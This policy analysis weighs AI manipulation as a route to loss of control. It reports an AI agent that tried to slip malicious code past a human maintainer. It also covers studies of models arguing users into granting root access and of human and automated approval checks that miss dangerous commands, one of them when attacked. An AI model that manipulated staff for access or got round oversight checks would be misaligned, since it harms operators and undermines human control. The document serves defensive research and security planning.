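Existing frameworks do not always match a threshold with the defence that suits it. Once a model substantially accelerates AI research, Google DeepMind recommends security measures that may include preventing unilateral access to it. This restriction would also help against a model that had manipulated one employee, since that employee could not act alone. But for its manipulation threshold, the company recommends a lower level of security, whose description doesn't mention the restriction. Headings can also be a poor guide to how a company thinks a danger works. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives harmful manipulation its own heading beside weapons and cybersecurity, but places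 all three in an assessment of dual-use capabilities, separate from loss of control.

### Matching the test to the role

Tests of mass persuasion usually measure how far people's opinions move on a scale. That is a reasonable measure if the danger is a gradual change in public opinion, but an engineer who receives a request for access has to decide whether to grant it, and can become more favourable to the idea without doing so. The engineer may also have a written procedure, a colleague to ask and a log that records the decision. A laboratory supplier may check the customer's address and licence before shipping anything. Their resistance depends on these safeguards as much as on what they believe, and studies of political attitudes do not measure the safeguards.

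Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how a gap can arise when cyber risk and manipulation are assessed separately. For cyber risk, the company studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, divided each into seven stages, and asked experts what each stage cost and how much of it AI could automate. The model then did well enough on hard hacking challenges to set off an early warning. For manipulation, the company measured changes in people's beliefs and behaviour, and the model did not reach the warning level. Both approaches are sensible, but neither measures how often the model could talk a technician into resetting a password. A company could fill the gap by including in its cyber analysis an estimate of how much cheaper each stage becomes when the attacker can deceive staff.

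### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues), which reports nine studies of one model, Gemini 3 Pro. The studies involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, finance and health.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In finance, for example, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, while in health they chose between two invented food supplements. The researchers then assigned them at random to three groups:

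- One group read cards that favoured one side, without any AI.
- Another group talked to a model that had a hidden goal of winning them over, but instructions not to deceive them or invent facts.
- The last group talked to a model that had the same kind of goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency.

Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could act on it. They could, for instance, sign a petition or ask to see an adviser. They could also give up part of a bonus payment to support a cause, invest in their chosen fund or try a supplement.

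| Subject | Beliefs, compared with reading cards | Actions, compared with reading cards |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Both versions of the model strengthened and reversed more views | More people invested their bonus, with no clear effect on asking for an adviser |
| Public policy | Both versions strengthened and reversed more views | More people agreed to sign a petition, with no clear effect on donations |
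| Health | Only the version told to manipulate reversed more views | No clear effect |

The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing views less often than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues concluded that results in one subject did not strongly predict results in the others. King (2026) put this more strongly in the company's announcement, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, writing that "success in one domain does not predict success in another". Results also varied by country, and participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

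This is a good reason not to use a test about politics to judge whether a model could deceive an engineer. It is weaker evidence that persuasion is several unrelated skills. Part of the difference between subjects may come from the comparison group, because the health cards, written as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because of its built-in safeguards. The researchers tested only one model, so they couldn't check whether models that are better at financial persuasion also tend to be better at political persuasion. The second analyst's account depends on that kind of general skill, so a comparison of many models across several subjects would be more useful.

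The study also separates how often a model tries to manipulate people from how often it succeeds. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet the model changed people's views and actions about equally often either way. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less success, though this doesn't show cause and effect. A monitor that counted these appeals could therefore miss the most effective persuaders.

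None of the nine studies resembles an attempt to persuade a company's staff. In the policy studies, the researchers invented the charities and stopped participants from leaving the browser window to look them up. This made sense for the experiment but removed the checks an engineer would rely on. Akbulut and colleagues note that they studied only one-to-one text conversations with no real harm at stake. King says the company will next study audio, video and the abilities of agents.

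### Testing requests for access

*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing the enabler role. The researchers asked models to argue for 600 claims, including some about "undermining control", such as that the user should grant the model root access (full control of a computer). Another AI played the user, and a third judged whether the model had tried to persuade the user. This avoids the cost and ethical problems of experimenting on people, but it measures only whether a model is willing to try, not whether a real administrator would agree. That willingness can also change quickly. Ordinary GPT-4o refused 10–40% of requests on the most harmful topics, but almost never refused after the researchers retrained it to remove its safeguards.

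A better test of the enabler role would use working technicians at a simulated company. An agent would send them requests for access among dozens of legitimate requests, and the researchers would count how many technicians agreed and how many reported the agent. They could repeat the test with a rule that staff must call the requester back on a known number. The difference between the two rounds would show how much the rule helps, which a funder needs to know and an attitude survey can't measure. Many companies already send their staff simulated phishing emails, so this test would raise fewer ethical problems than trying to radicalise volunteers.

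### Defences that work on several routes

Some defences help whether the AI system is trying to reach a power grid or a pathogen, because they protect a decision that the system might have to influence in either case.

**Independent confirmation of identity.** Staff confirm who is asking through a channel the requester doesn't control, or a login system does it for them. Teaching people to spot deception seems much less effective. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* describes a randomised experiment that sent ten kinds of deceptive email to more than 19,500 health workers over eight months. Training people after they clicked on a link made them only 2% less likely to click on another. Cutting the chance that manipulation works by 2%, from 50% to 49%, would lower the result of the second analyst's model by about a tenth of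 a point.

Most people hardly looked at that training, and better training may do more. Staff who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to be fooled later, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Cybersecurity training fails to stop phishing*, though very few completed it and they may have been more careful to begin with. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that the failure rate fell 52% within six to eight months at an organisation that kept sending simulated emails and gave immediate feedback, but its design couldn't rule out other explanations. The failure rate there settled at 4.2%. An attacker may need only one employee to fall for an email, and at that rate about 42 of 1,000 recipients would.

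The San Diego researchers recommend spending the money on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, and on password managers that work only on the genuine website. Both limit the damage an employee can do by believing a false message. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) reports that multifactor authentication can block over 99% of attacks on people's accounts. The Record's *Microsoft warns of a 32% surge in identity hacks* reports that more than 97% of such attacks target passwords, so the 99% figure is weak evidence of protection against careful deception. An agent that persuaded a help desk to register a new device, or an administrator to run a command personally, would not need to defeat the login system.

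**Two-person approval of irreversible acts** requires a second person's agreement before anyone can delete backups, copy a model's weights or ship a dangerous material, so an attacker has to deceive two people. The benefit depends on how carefully each person checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers had to approve the actions of the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. If two such people reviewed every command independently, they would catch about 25% of the dangerous ones.

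People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only 5% after 50 or more requests, so approval works better when it is rare. In ordinary use, people reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests. This suggests that they read the plans, though it doesn't prove they judge them well. An organisation should therefore reserve two-person approval for a short list of actions it can't undo.

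An automated check caught 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, the testers weren't working on their own systems, and no one was trying to persuade them. A capable AI system might also learn to fool the automated check. When Apollo Research attacked the check with synthetic examples, it missed 12% before improvements and 7% afterwards. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to important systems.

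Limiting agents' unsupervised contact with strangers gives them fewer chances to deceive people. After one of its agents tried to get malicious code past a human maintainer, AISI decided to require staff to justify giving a test internet access, and began adding controls on what agents can reach. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an action as it happens. The unsanctioned activity took place over about four days in July 2026 before a general security alert exposed it, and staff then stopped it within an hour. This suggests that earlier detection would have helped a lot, but AISI has not yet shown how well the new controls work.

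Restricting agents' messages is a bigger drawback outside a laboratory, where many agents are useful because they write to customers and suppliers. A company could let agents answer people who have already made contact, and require approval before they approach anyone new or ask for money or access. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets an agent work on his own code without approvals but checks every review it writes of other people's code. This is one person's habit and doesn't show that the approach works, but it focuses human attention on the messages an agent sends to other people.

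### Defences against mass persuasion

Defences for public debate have a different purpose. They help people judge a message, or help investigators find out who is behind it.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether this disclosure makes a chatbot less persuasive. They had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it while hiding its purpose. Some participants saw no notice, others saw a prominent AI label, and the rest saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its goal.

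Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice and 13.1 points with the AI label, so the label made almost no difference. When people could see the chatbot's instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points. The label probably failed because it was redundant, since at least 98% of every group knew they had talked to an AI. Learning what the chatbot had been told to do made people argue back more.

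Halving the effect is impressive for a single card of text, though Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may get used to such notices. The bigger problem in takeover scenarios is that the notice has to be true. A political campaign can be legally required to publish its chatbot's instructions, and an auditor can check them. But a misaligned AI system would not disclose its goals, and the company running it might not know them.

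**Provenance of content.** A provenance record shows where an image, recording or text came from and how people have altered it. It could expose a forged video of a minister announcing a surrender, because the video's origin is direct evidence of whether the event happened. It is less useful against an argument, which may be just as convincing when readers know a machine wrote it. In the 2025 experiment reported in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, policy messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on average. Of the participants who saw a label naming an AI or human author, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on persuasion or on people's willingness to share the message.

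**Detection of influence campaigns.** Investigators look for signs of coordination, such as groups of accounts posting the same material, and platforms can then remove those accounts. The EU's diplomatic service recorded 540 incidents in 2025, which shows that investigators find many campaigns, but not how many others went unnoticed or whether exposing a campaign changed the minds of people it had already reached. Detection would also do little about a private AI adviser, which leaves few traces.

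### A separate budget line

Even someone who regards persuasion as an enabler might want to fund defences against it separately, because each team would otherwise spend too little on them. In the second analyst's model, technical measures would cut the cyber team's risk from 3% to 1.5%, while halving the chance that manipulation works would cut it only to 2%. For the weapons team, technical measures would cut the risk to 1% and the defences against manipulation would cut it to 1.25%. If the programmes cost the same, each team will sensibly choose its own technical measures, and nobody will fund the defences against manipulation, which would reduce total risk the most.

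The argument is strongest for research. A study like Google DeepMind's needs thousands of participants and an ethics committee, and several teams can use the results. A budget holder could also compare the teams' reports, which is otherwise no one's job. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has separate headings for defining responsibilities and allocating resources, so a company can fund such work without declaring persuasion a route to takeover.

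Critics can reply that the most promising defences are ordinary security measures. Two-person approval also stops a hacker who has stolen one employee's account, so it would be worth having even if manipulation never worked. The security department already runs such controls, and paying for them from another budget could duplicate work or cause arguments about who is in charge. A budget labelled "persuasion" might also attract proposals for more opinion studies, which are easier to run than tests on technicians. Worse, the cyber team might leave manipulation out of its own scenarios, as in the earlier example of the company with three teams.

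These objections are convincing for the controls but not for measurement, which no existing team has much reason to fund. A reasonable compromise is a small separate budget for testing and comparing results across teams, while the departments that run help desks, laboratories and computer systems pay for their own safeguards. The budget holder would need the authority to make those departments take part in tests. Its size should also depend on the test results. If agents that are forbidden to deceive anyone reach their targets through software almost as often as agents that are allowed to deceive, manipulation has good substitutes, and most of the next year's money should go to cyber defence.
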